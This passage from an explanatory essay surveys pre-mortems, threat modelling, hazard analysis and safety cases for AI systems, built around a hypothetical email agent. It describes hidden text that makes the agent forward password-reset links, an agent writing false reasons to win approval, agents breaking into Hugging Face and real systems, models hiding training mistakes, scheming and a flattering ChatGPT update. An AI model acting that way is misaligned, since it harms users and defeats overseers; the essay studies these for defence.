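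An AI company has similar reasons for caution. If a lawyer on the email agent's team writes that the agent will leak medical letters, and it does, the note could become evidence that the company knew of the risk. But without a record, the team cannot return to its list every few months, as Klein recommends, and a new employee cannot find out why the server limits replies. People outside the room also cannot check whether the company acted on the warnings.

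The company could keep a record of the predicted failures and the decisions but leave out the names of the people who raised the failures, much as NASA removes pilots' names from their reports. That would protect employees from their managers, though it would not protect the company in court. A year after release, someone could also compare the record with the incidents that had happened, and count the failures the team missed and the predicted failures that had not occurred. The research so far does not include such a test.

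### AI developers and their models

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published an account of a pre-mortem on one of its own systems, though they may well run them privately. The closest published practice is a team at Anthropic that reviews the company's safety work and, in the words of *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, "looks for holes". This has the same purpose as a pre-mortem, but it relies on a standing team of specialists, so it does not draw out what a quiet engineer on the project already suspects.

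Researchers have done more with pre-mortems by language models, usually by telling a model to consider how its own answer could go wrong. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models list possible harms, analyse the consequences and only then write an answer that avoided them. They tested this on harmful requests in medicine, finance and law, and had other language models score the answers' harmfulness from 1 to 5. One small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, scored 3.38 without special instructions, 2.64 with an ordinary safety instruction and 2.17 with the pre-mortem. It scored 3.50 when told only to reason before answering, so the improvement seems to have come from thinking about failure rather than from reasoning in general.

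Planning tasks show a similar benefit. *SIMMER* (2026) had models write plans for a simulated world, which made it possible to count failures instead of relying on a judge's opinion. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 first simulated what could go wrong, their plans had 73 to 80 percent fewer immediate failures and about 70 percent fewer latent ones. Asking these models to criticise and revise their plans helped less, and asking weaker models to do so helped little or made their plans worse.

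Pre-mortems have done less for predictions about the real world. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried 38 prompts with four models from 2024 on 100 questions about future events. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Typical scores were a little above 0.2, and the pre-mortem prompt improved the score by 0.008, which was not statistically significant.

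Models are also poor at predicting what their own forecasts will depend on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models which factual questions would divide their forecasts, then generated several forecasts for each event to see where they actually disagreed. For 59 basketball games, they grouped the predicted and actual points of disagreement by meaning. Only 13.4 percent of the groups contained both kinds, compared with 39.2 percent when the labels were shuffled at random. The result was similar for 15 events from a public forecasting site, where one of the 11 prompts was a pre-mortem. Most of the models were small, and a disagreement between forecasts is not the same as a cause of failure. Still, the email agent's developer should be wary of asking a model once why its plan will fail and treating the answer as complete. Running the request many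 times and comparing the answers would take little effort, and the team could do this after writing its own lists, so that the model's suggestions do not narrow what people think of.

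## Threat modelling and hazard analysis

Threat modelling and hazard analysis are more systematic than a pre-mortem, which depends on what a few people happen to think of in an hour. The team draws a diagram of the system, then asks the same questions about each part in turn.

A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause harm, by which steps, and where someone can block them. It usually starts from an adversary. Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, reduce the process to four questions from the security specialist Adam Shostack: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job.

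A hazard analysis is a systematic search for a system's unsafe states and their causes, whether or not anyone intends harm. For the email agent, a threat modeller might start with a thief who wants password-reset links and ask how the thief could get them. A hazard analyst might start with a private email being sent to the wrong person and look for possible causes, including a mistyped address or a tired user.

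### STRIDE

STRIDE is a method for finding security threats, named after the initials of six kinds of attack. *TRACE* (2026), which compares threat-modelling methods, credits it to Kohnfelder and Garg at Microsoft. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* recommends this kind of review both for new systems and for updates to old ones. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, set out four steps:

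1. Draw a data-flow diagram. It shows the people and systems outside, the programs inside, the places that store data, and the flows between them. Write down any assumptions, such as whether an attacker can read the traffic.
2. Match each element to the kinds of attack that apply to it. All six apply to a program. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to stored data and data flows, while spoofing and repudiation apply to outsiders.
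3. For each match, go through a checklist of specific attacks and drop those that the assumptions rule out.
4. Write up each remaining threat, including how to prevent or detect it.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) adds that the team should judge each threat's likelihood and impact, and record the risk that remains after any countermeasures.

The email agent's diagram would include the user, the strangers who write to the user, the agent, the mail server and the mailbox. The six kinds of attack then suggest threats like these:

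| Kind of attack | What it means | Threat to the email agent | Possible safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | A thief writes from an address that resembles the user's and asks for a passport scan | The agent takes orders only through the user's signed-in account |
| Tampering | Altering data or software without permission | An intruder edits old messages that the agent consults | The server rejects messages that have changed since they arrived |
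| Repudiation | Denying an action | A user agrees to a price, regrets it and blames the agent | A log records whether the user or the agent wrote each reply |
| Information disclosure | Obtaining private information | A stranger asks a friendly question, and the agent answers with details from a medical letter | The agent can read only the conversation it is answering |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Someone sends 100,000 messages and uses up the agent's daily allowance | The server limits messages from each sender |
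| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | Hidden text in a message makes the agent forward password-reset links | The server hides messages with such links from the agent |

The fourth row shows that the hold on attachments does not catch secrets that the agent types into the body of a reply.

The last row fits STRIDE less neatly. The agent has permission to forward mail, so the stranger gets the links without breaking into anything. *TRACE* lists among STRIDE's weaknesses that its categories do not cover who is acting or whether anyone authorised the action. STRIDE also has no way of ranking threats, and its companion scoring scheme, DREAD, fell out of favour because the scores were too subjective.

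A team can add categories suited to its product. LINDDUN, a similarly structured method for identifying privacy threats, includes "unawareness", which would prompt the team to consider patients who do not know that an AI system is reading their letters to a doctor.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) does not need an attacker. The aerospace and car industries have used it widely, and hospitals took it up in the early 1990s. As Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe it, a team drawn from several professions maps a process step by step and lists how each step could fail, why, and with what effect. The team then gives each failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10:

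- Severity: how serious the harm could be.
- Occurrence: how often the failure is likely to happen.
- Detection: how hard it would be to notice, with 10 for a failure that people would almost certainly miss.

Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. Two failures of the email agent might score as follows:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
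| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent is too casual with the user's clients | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |
| The agent sends a medical letter to the wrong person | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |

The two failures tie, although most people would want to fix the leaked letter first. If the team then decides both are slightly worse than it thought and adds one point to each severity score, the casual tone rises to 256 and the leaked letter only to 216.

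Shebl and colleagues use these scores to explain why multiplying them is a problem. The scores only rank failures. An 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. The team could avoid the worst mistakes by looking at severity first and using the other two scores only to rank failures of similar severity.

The people doing the scoring also disagree. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found considerable differences between team members' scores and showed that different ways of combining scores can change which failures rank highest. They suggest that teams discuss the scores until they agree, because the discussion brings out people's reasons. The multiplication is still used, for example in a Finnish children's hospital department studied by Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) in *Testing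 Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*.

### Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis

FMEA looks for steps that fail, but an accident can also happen when every part does what its designers intended. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, therefore looks at control. A controller is anything that gives instructions, such as a manager, a team, a program or an AI agent. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

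1. List the losses that nobody is willing to accept and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the controllers and what they control, with instructions going one way and feedback coming back.
3. Take each instruction in turn and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why someone or something might give that unsafe instruction, or why a safe one might have no effect.

The third stage uses four questions. The table applies them to two instructions in the email agent's system, one from the user and one from the company's staff.

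| Question | The user approves an attachment | Staff withdraw the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What if nobody gives the instruction? | An urgent letter never reaches a doctor | A leak continues because nobody on duty thinks they have the authority |
| What if giving it causes harm? | The letter goes to the wrong person | A false alarm leaves users without replies they were relying on |
| What if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | The user approves the message, and the agent then changes the file | Staff wait until Monday's meeting |
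| What if it lasts too long or stops too soon? | "Always allow this person" still applies after the person's account has been stolen | The agent goes back into service before anyone has fixed the fault |

At the fourth stage, the team would ask why a user might approve a letter to the wrong person. Perhaps the approval screen shows only a file name such as "scan_0417.pdf", and the user assumes that the server has already checked the address, while the server relies on the user's approval as the check. Nobody has then compared the letter with the recipient, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Showing the letter's first page next to the full address would help.

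For the email agent, STRIDE and STPA both reveal the risk of letters reaching the wrong people. STRIDE leads more directly to the flood of messages and the user who blames the agent, while STPA leads more directly to the approval that lasts too long and the staff who lack authority. An STPA team can include attackers in its analysis, but it has to think of them itself at the fourth stage. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* describes a trial of STRIDE on a test version of an electricity-grid monitoring system. The method was quick and worked well on individual components, but it could miss threats that arise only from interactions between components.

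STPA also covers the people who run a system. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue after an alert, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A team could have asked the first of the four questions, "What if nobody stops the test?", without predicting the attack. However, a known failure is easy to fit into a table afterwards, so trials in which people did not know the answers are better evidence of whether STPA works.

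### How much STRIDE users miss

Scandariato and colleagues observed 57 master's students over three years. In the main part of the study, 41 of them, in ten teams, analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. On average, a team spent a total of 25 hours and reported 26 threats, of which 21 were correct. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, averaged 81 percent. But the teams also missed about 39 threats each, so recall, the share of applicable threats that they found, averaged only 36 percent.

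The best team found 53 threats and missed two, although it also reported 15 that were wrong. Spending longer did not clearly help. The students considered the method fairly easy and did not seem to realise how much they were missing.

The researchers counted a threat as missed only if it was in Microsoft's catalogue and applied to the system. The 36 percent therefore measures how well beginners apply a list of known attacks, and doesn't account for attacks missing from the list. The email agent's team would be unlikely to find the threat of hidden instructions in a catalogue written before AI agents, however carefully they used it.

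Precision has varied widely between studies. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 students, mostly in pairs, analyse a home-monitoring system. Some went through the system diagram element by element, and others looked at each interaction between elements. Precision averaged 40 percent in the first group and 43 percent in the second, compared with 62 and 58 percent in the experiment they were repeating. Neither study found a significant difference in precision between the two versions, although the earlier one found a significant difference in recall. The pairs had less time than the larger teams in the earlier experiment, and Mbaka and Tuma marked a threat as wrong if the students had not described it properly. One pair gave 63 wrong answers. The replication did not count missed threats, so it cannot confirm or contradict the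 low recall.

A longer list is also not necessarily more useful. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), an industrial case study, compared a technique that considers risk at the start with one that leaves it until the end. People who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether attacks were feasible. The others found more medium and low-priority threats and finished early. The email agent's team might therefore benefit from deciding which losses would be worst before it opens the checklist.

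### Whether separate teams agree

Shebl and colleagues tested failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in two English hospitals run by the same organisation. A team at each hospital analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams mapped the process in much the same way, and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams also scored the failures very differently, so the two hospitals would have fixed different problems first.

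The overlap gives a rough idea of how many failures neither team found, by the same calculation that works for two pre-mortem groups:

50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

Together the teams listed 83 different failures, which leaves about 64 that neither team listed. This crude estimate will be too high if the teams described the same failure in different ways, and too low if both tended to list the obvious ones.

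The researchers also compared the lists with the hospitals' incident reports from 2006 to 2009. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, which neither team had thought of, although they were the most common kind of incident in the records. In FMEA, people ask how each step could go wrong, and perhaps it is easy to forget that a step might not happen at all. In the third stage of STPA, analysts ask about that possibility first.

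The teams expected most failures to recur at least once a month, but staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. This difference does not prove the teams wrong, because many incidents go unreported. The missed doses are clearer evidence against the teams, because they happened and neither team had listed them.

FMEA is also much slower than a pre-mortem. *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) advises a team doing a narrow first analysis to set aside 10 to 15 hours for meetings.

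### Comparisons of STPA with older methods

The best test of a hazard analysis would be to keep its list of causes and compare it with what went wrong over the system's lifetime. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) recommends such studies, but notes that researchers often compare methods with one another instead. Several researchers have concluded that STPA is effective, especially for interactions between components.

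*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. On its measure of effectiveness, people using STPA scored 12 percent higher on average than those using FMEA and 21 percent higher than those using fault trees. They also took 22 minutes longer than the FMEA users and 28 minutes longer than the fault tree users, which might account for some of the advantage.

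Mylius cites a more practical trial at Google. Two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to look for reliability weaknesses in a service. They found defects that, had they been fixed early, would probably not have gone on to cause at least four major incidents. The effort was modest, but the estimate of prevented incidents was made in hindsight, and Google had no second team using another method for comparison.

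### Measured results in New York

The strongest evidence that threat modelling changes what an organisation does comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. *The Battle for New York* describes how, in 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught 25 Cyber Command staff a method called Center of Gravity. Each person identifies the asset their work most depends on, lists what that asset needs and what could disable it, and writes a plan to defend it. Staff had an hour's class and an hour's individual session, and took 37 minutes on average to complete an analysis.

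The staff proposed 147 defensive measures. By their own account, about a third were new, and nearly another third would improve existing defences. After 30 days, 21 of the 25 said they had put at least one of their ideas into practice. The researchers then checked the results of three changes over 120 days:

- The city installed 1,331 new sensors on computers that it had not been monitoring. They detected 541 separate intrusion attempts, which staff were able to deal with.
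- It added a second login step to 80 accounts. This step stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges.
- It invited outside researchers to look for flaws for 24 hours. They found three unknown ones in a public web server, and the city repaired them.

The five accounts are the most convincing result. The attackers had apparently got past the password but failed at the second login step, which the city had not previously required for these accounts. The 541 attempts are harder to interpret because more sensors detect more attempts, and nobody knows how many of these would have caused harm.

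The study also had no comparison group, and the measures were ordinary. Security specialists have recommended a second login step for years, and an outside consultant with a standard checklist might have proposed the same measures. But the city had been following the relevant standards without adopting these measures, and the exercise led people to adopt them. Two senior managers reviewed every plan, and staff posted the urgent tasks on a wall in their main meeting room. Pre-mortem teams often lack such follow-through.

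Crediting an analysis with reducing accidents is even harder when other measures are introduced with it. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis combined with bundled management measures* describes an intensive-care unit where staff used FMEA to pick six high-risk failures out of 47. They introduced a bundle of infection-control measures at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the analysis.

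### What AI developers publish

Mylius reviewed the safety frameworks that leading AI developers had published by 2025 and, like Campos and colleagues, found no systematic method of identifying hazards. Some frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting. The companies may do more in private, but an outsider could see from the frameworks which dangers they had chosen, not how they had searched for others.

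*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found a similar gap. Many frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, such as help with biological weapons, and on its tendencies, such as hiding its abilities in tests. They cover less systematically how people will use the model and what access it will have. Capability thresholds reflect the same emphasis. Yet two email agents built on the same model can carry very different risks if one only drafts replies and the other sends them. Much of the danger in the Hugging Face intrusion also came from the set-up, including the shared credentials and the lack of monitoring.

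Mylius proposes that a company without a structured method try STPA on one threat that worries it. One or two people would learn the method, which takes a few weeks for someone who already works in system safety. They would interview colleagues who know the system, diagram its controls and compare their findings with the company's existing list. The company would record the cost and any important failures missing from that list, then decide whether to go further.

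Mylius also answers several objections. The analysis takes time, but a company can start with its worst possible losses and reuse much of the diagram for later products. The method relies on judgement, but numerical methods also work poorly when a failure has no precedent. A written diagram helps show what needs rechecking after a change, and investigators could use it after an incident. Splitting the work into small, defined questions would let language models do some of it, though Mylius cites researchers who still regard AI-written safety arguments as experimental.

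These benefits are plausible, but Mylius has only demonstrated the method on paper and recommends a trial on a real system. He also argues that nobody can be highly confident of having found every significant risk without a systematic method. That may be true, but the students who used STRIDE, which is systematic, still missed most of the threats on its checklist. A company that builds a safety case on a hazard analysis needs some evidence of how much the analysis missed.

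### Can anyone analyse a model they do not understand?

Ziosi and colleagues point out that methods such as FMEA were developed for engineering systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour, and are hard to apply to general-purpose AI. An engineer can analyse a pump because it has a known purpose and a limited number of ways to fail. But developers discover many of a frontier model's abilities only after training, and customers then connect the model to tools and give it tasks the developers never considered. Records of past incidents, which favour events that attracted publicity, only partly make up for this difficulty.

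Mylius responds by analysing the system around the model. The email agent's team can assume that the model will try to send a medical letter to a stranger, without needing to know why, and ask what happens next. The agent reaches the outside world through the mail server, whose rules the team can read and test. Ziosi and colleagues describe another approach, by Wisakanto and colleagues, in which analysts start from broad features of an AI system, such as its abilities, knowledge and access, and trace how each could lead to harm.

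This reply works only if the diagram is accurate. A careful diagram of OpenAI's hacking tests could have shown that the agents were able to write to the package store and read each other's files there. But no diagram would have included the unknown flaws in the store that the agents later exploited. At best, the analyst could have assumed that the store might fail as a barrier and asked what other barriers would remain.

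The diagram also represents language poorly. It may show a single line from the email agent to its user, labelled "asks for approval", but the agent can write anything in that request, including a persuasive false reason to say yes. The more capable the model, the less the team can infer from that line about what the agent could write. A fixed approval screen that shows the file and the address, but none of the agent's own words, would greatly limit what the agent could communicate.

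The objection therefore rules out a complete list of failures, but a partial list can still lead to useful safeguards. The objection matters more to the developer of a general-purpose model, who cannot foresee every product that customers will build, than to a company with one email agent and one mail server. That company should still write down everything it assumes the model cannot do, such as imitating the user's style well enough to fool a colleague. When the company replaces the model, it can test those assumptions first and redo the parts of the analysis that depended on them.

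## Safety cases

A hazard analysis gives the email agent's developer a list of dangers and possible safeguards, but the list alone doesn't show whether the agent is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence, in which the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. Everyone starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise.

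A safety case can draw on similar-looking documents, such as test reports, risk registers and certificates, but its author also has to explain why together they show that the risk is acceptable. A test report gives results, such as 1,000 replies without a leak, but readers have to work out what they prove. A risk register lists known risks and who is responsible for each. A certificate records that an authority found the product to comply with a set of rules, which may not cover the way people will use it.

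### A safety case for the email agent

A safety case has five main parts:

- The top claim is the statement that the developer wants to establish.
- The context says which version of the system, which users and which conditions the claim covers.
- Sub-claims are smaller statements that would together make the top claim true.
- Evidence supports each sub-claim.
- Defeaters are doubts that would break a step of the argument if they turned out to be right.

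*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top claim identify the exact versions of the system and model, the tools the system can use, what it is authorized to do, and how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the email agent's developer wants to run a three-month trial in which the agent sends about 20 replies a day for each of 500 users. Its top claim is that version 1 of the agent will send a private file to the wrong person at most once in 100,000 replies. The trial would produce about 900,000 replies, so the claim allows for up to nine leaked files. The developer has to decide whether nine is acceptable before it writes the rest of the argument.

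| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company knows the important ways in which a file could reach the wrong person | Lists from a pre-mortem and two hazard analyses | All three teams missed the same failure |
| No file leaves the mail server without the user's approval | The server blocked 10,000 attempts to get round the hold | Someone switches the hold off during the trial |
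| Users notice a wrong file or address before they approve it | Staff caught 57 of 60 planted mistakes | The staff knew that they were taking a test |
| The company can withdraw the agent within ten minutes | Two successful drills | Both drills took place during office hours |

The third sub-claim is the weakest. Even in a favourable test, staff missed 5 percent of the mistakes. If the agent chose a wrong file or address once in 1,000 replies, one reply in 20,000 would leak a file, which is five times the limit. The argument needs a fifth sub-claim, that the agent makes such mistakes at most once in 5,000 replies. Since *n* trials without a mistake give an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the mistake rate, the company would need about 15,000 test replies without a mistake to support this sub-claim. If busy users miss half of the mistakes instead of 5 percent, the agent can make at most one mistake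 in 50,000 replies, and the company would need about 150,000 test replies without one.

Each of the four pieces of evidence looks credible on its own, so nobody would have found this gap by reading them separately. The argument also has a flaw that no amount of testing will fix. Its top claim is only about files, so it would still be true if the agent typed the contents of a medical letter into the body of a reply.

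*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording why someone raised each doubt, how much it could weaken the argument, and what people were assuming when they judged it. If the company dismisses the worry about busy users because it expects people in the trial to send few attachments, it should record that expectation. Staff can then reopen the question if users start getting 50 approval requests a day.

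### Putting a number on confidence

Multiplying the probabilities of the sub-claims is an unreliable way to estimate the chance that all of them are true, because the result depends on how the author divides up the argument. If the developer is 95 percent sure of each of the five sub-claims, and they are independent, the result is 0.95^5, or about 77 percent. If the author merges two of them into one and is 95 percent sure of that, the result rises to about 81 percent, although the agent is no safer. The sub-claims are also unlikely to be independent, since several could fail together if the company has misunderstood how people use email.

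Researchers have proposed more sophisticated ways of calculating confidence. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, reviewed these methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and showed that they could give implausible results. The inventors had usually supported their methods with an example in which the answer looked reasonable, rather than an experiment or a comparison with past systems. *Defeater Cards* adds that people can manipulate confidence scores to create "an illusion of rigor".

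The argument can still include numbers. The calculation about busy users is useful because the company could measure each quantity in it. A single score for the whole case is much harder to check.

### Piper Alpha

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. In 1984 it began requiring something similar from chemical plants with large stocks of dangerous substances. Offshore oil platforms still operated mainly under detailed equipment rules, with inspectors checking compliance.

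On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fires that followed killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case for its installation. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992, and eventually operators could keep working only if the regulator had accepted their safety case.

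Safety cases are a tool for thinking about accidents in advance, but the government required them offshore only after the Piper Alpha disaster. The nuclear industry had already been using them for more than 20 years. The disaster made the government willing to impose them on an industry that had operated without them. AI developers today are in a similar position to offshore operators before the disaster, because the methods are available and no law yet forces most developers to use them.

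### What the offshore record shows

Recorded oil and gas leaks on British installations fell from more than 200 a year in the late 1990s to roughly half that by the mid-2010s. The drop can't simply be credited to safety cases, because Britain's oil and gas output fell by even more over those years. The raw count therefore exaggerates the improvement, although output is an imperfect measure of how many leaks to expect, since an old platform can leak whether it produces much or little.

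There is also no good baseline, because the regulator began its detailed database of leaks in 1992, at almost the same time as safety cases and as a result of the same inquiry. Other reforms came at about the same time. A new regulator took over, operators fitted emergency valves to pipelines, and workers gained elected safety representatives. Norway, which does not make operators submit a safety case for acceptance, also reduced its larger leaks in the 2000s.

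The absence of another Piper Alpha is weaker evidence for safety cases than it appears. By 1988 the British industry had had one disaster on that scale in about 20 years of offshore production, which suggests a rate of very roughly 5 percent a year. If that rate had not fallen since 1993, the industry would still have had about an 18 percent chance of going 33 years without another.

An accepted safety case also did not ensure that equipment was maintained. Between 2004 and 2007, the regulator's inspectors visited about 100 offshore installations and found many in poor physical condition, even though every operator had an accepted safety case.

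Better evidence from other industries is scarce. In a 2017 report for NASA, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They sorted the claimed benefits of assurance cases into seven groups and set out the evidence for and against each. An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a safety case, but it can concern other properties, such as security. Practitioners mostly consider the method effective, but people who have built careers on a method are likely to think well of it. Buhl and colleagues, who report this favorable view, also say there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

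### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. Design changes made decades earlier had created the danger, and someone should have found it while preparing the aircraft's recent safety case.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, describes how the manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared that safety case between 2001 and 2005 with the Ministry of Defence and the consultancy QinetiQ. BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified when it handed over its work. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, so people treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

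Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident. If he was right, the accident is evidence only against careless safety cases. But three organisations with long experience of aircraft worked on the Nimrod safety case, and none stopped the work. A method that depends on people doubting a system they trust will often fail in the same way. An AI developer whose last five models caused no disaster may assume the sixth is safe, much as BAE assumed the Nimrod was.

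### Does arguing for safety blind people to danger?

Nancy Leveson helped develop the hazard analysis method STPA. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Designers already try to make the system work, so a safety engineer is most useful when trying to show how it could hurt someone.

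Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one includes a search for hazards, because its author has to list defeaters and an independent reviewer has to try to break the argument. Under Leveson's alternative, somebody must still decide whether to release the email agent after its team has searched for hazards and added safeguards. Writing down the reasons for that decision lets other people challenge them.

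The reply is persuasive about well-run safety cases, but if it is right, the protection comes from the people looking for faults. If the reviewer reports to the manager who wants to launch, or has only a week to read 200 pages, the defeaters (reasons a claim might be wrong) may be as one-sided as the claims. In the Nimrod case, independent advice did not prevent the failure.

Another remedy is to have someone write a "risk case", which argues that a system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave wanted risk cases to replace safety cases, to keep attention on what could go wrong. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggested that reviewers of advanced AI read a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Their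 correction of the history is fair, but it doesn't show that paying a second team to argue that the email agent will leak would be a waste of money.

### Safety cases for AI models

Clymer and colleagues divided the safety arguments an AI developer might make into four kinds. The developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. In 2024 most developers could rely on the first, known as an inability argument. This argument becomes harder to make as models improve, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

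Buhl and colleagues also sketched a possible inability argument. Its top claim is that a model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. To support this claim, the developer identifies abilities that the model would need to cause such harm and presents tests showing that it lacks them. The argument allows for a year of improvements in how people use the model, after which the developer has to write a new case.

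The number is only an illustration, but supporting it would take a very strong argument. By the 3/*n* rule, experience alone could support it only after about 30 million years without such an event. Almost all of the confidence must therefore come from showing that the tests measure the right abilities and that the argument omits no route to catastrophe.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers have published templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues point out that one such template moves from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. It doesn't explain why a model's failure on some hacking tests would rule out every new attack.

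Their main, broader complaint is that the AI literature mostly treats a safety case as something to write when a finished model is about to be released, based on tests that failed to find a problem. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. The equivalent for an AI developer would include what it left out of the training data, why it chose a training method, and what it will do if the model misbehaves a year later.

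Buhl and colleagues mention that some safety cases start before development and that developers could use them for decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues object that few people have worked out how to do this. For the email agent, a case begun early would record why the company thought the agent needed to send attachments at all. By the week before release, the company may instead be asking whether the hold on attachments works.

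Focusing on catastrophe also leaves out smaller harms. Clymer and colleagues were concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask when a flaw such as a badly specified goal becomes a hazard under such a definition, and who decides. A safety case limited to catastrophes would probably not have covered the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The worked example from Feakins and colleagues has the same limit. Its top claim is that the AI system does not lead to a catastrophic impact, and it covers only two dangers, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction. The example shows how a fuller argument could be laid out, but they have not yet tested whether this would help find more problems.

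They give an example of why the argument has to continue after release. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method had reduced scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent in tests, which Feakins and colleagues read as an implicit argument for accepting the remaining risk. A year later, OpenAI disclosed that newer models had hidden mistakes during training. The original measurement may have been sound for the older models, but it could not simply be reused in a safety case for the newer ones.

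Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion, has argued that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence because writing safety cases harms people's thinking. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. They agree with him that there is a danger of what engineers call "paper safety", in which the document merely approves a decision already made.

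### Anthropic's risk reports

The fullest published documents of this kind come from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the models the company had deployed by that summer posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published an internal review and a review by METR alongside the report.

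The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* is broader than a normal safety case because it covers the company's activities as a whole rather than one model. The closest part to a safety case is the section on sabotage, which means a model using its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have dangerous goals, given how it was trained and how earlier models behaved, and that tests found none. It also argues that the model could not have undermined those tests and has limited ability to carry out long tasks or reason without leaving a trace. Security and monitoring provide a further barrier. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

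In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence in a version of the sabotage argument generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Anthropic did not yet know that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January, one of the incidents it covers in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had based its argument partly on observed behaviour without having read the record of this important incident in its own files, though the break-in does not prove that the model had dangerous goals. The incident came to light because Anthropic had to show the files to an outsider.

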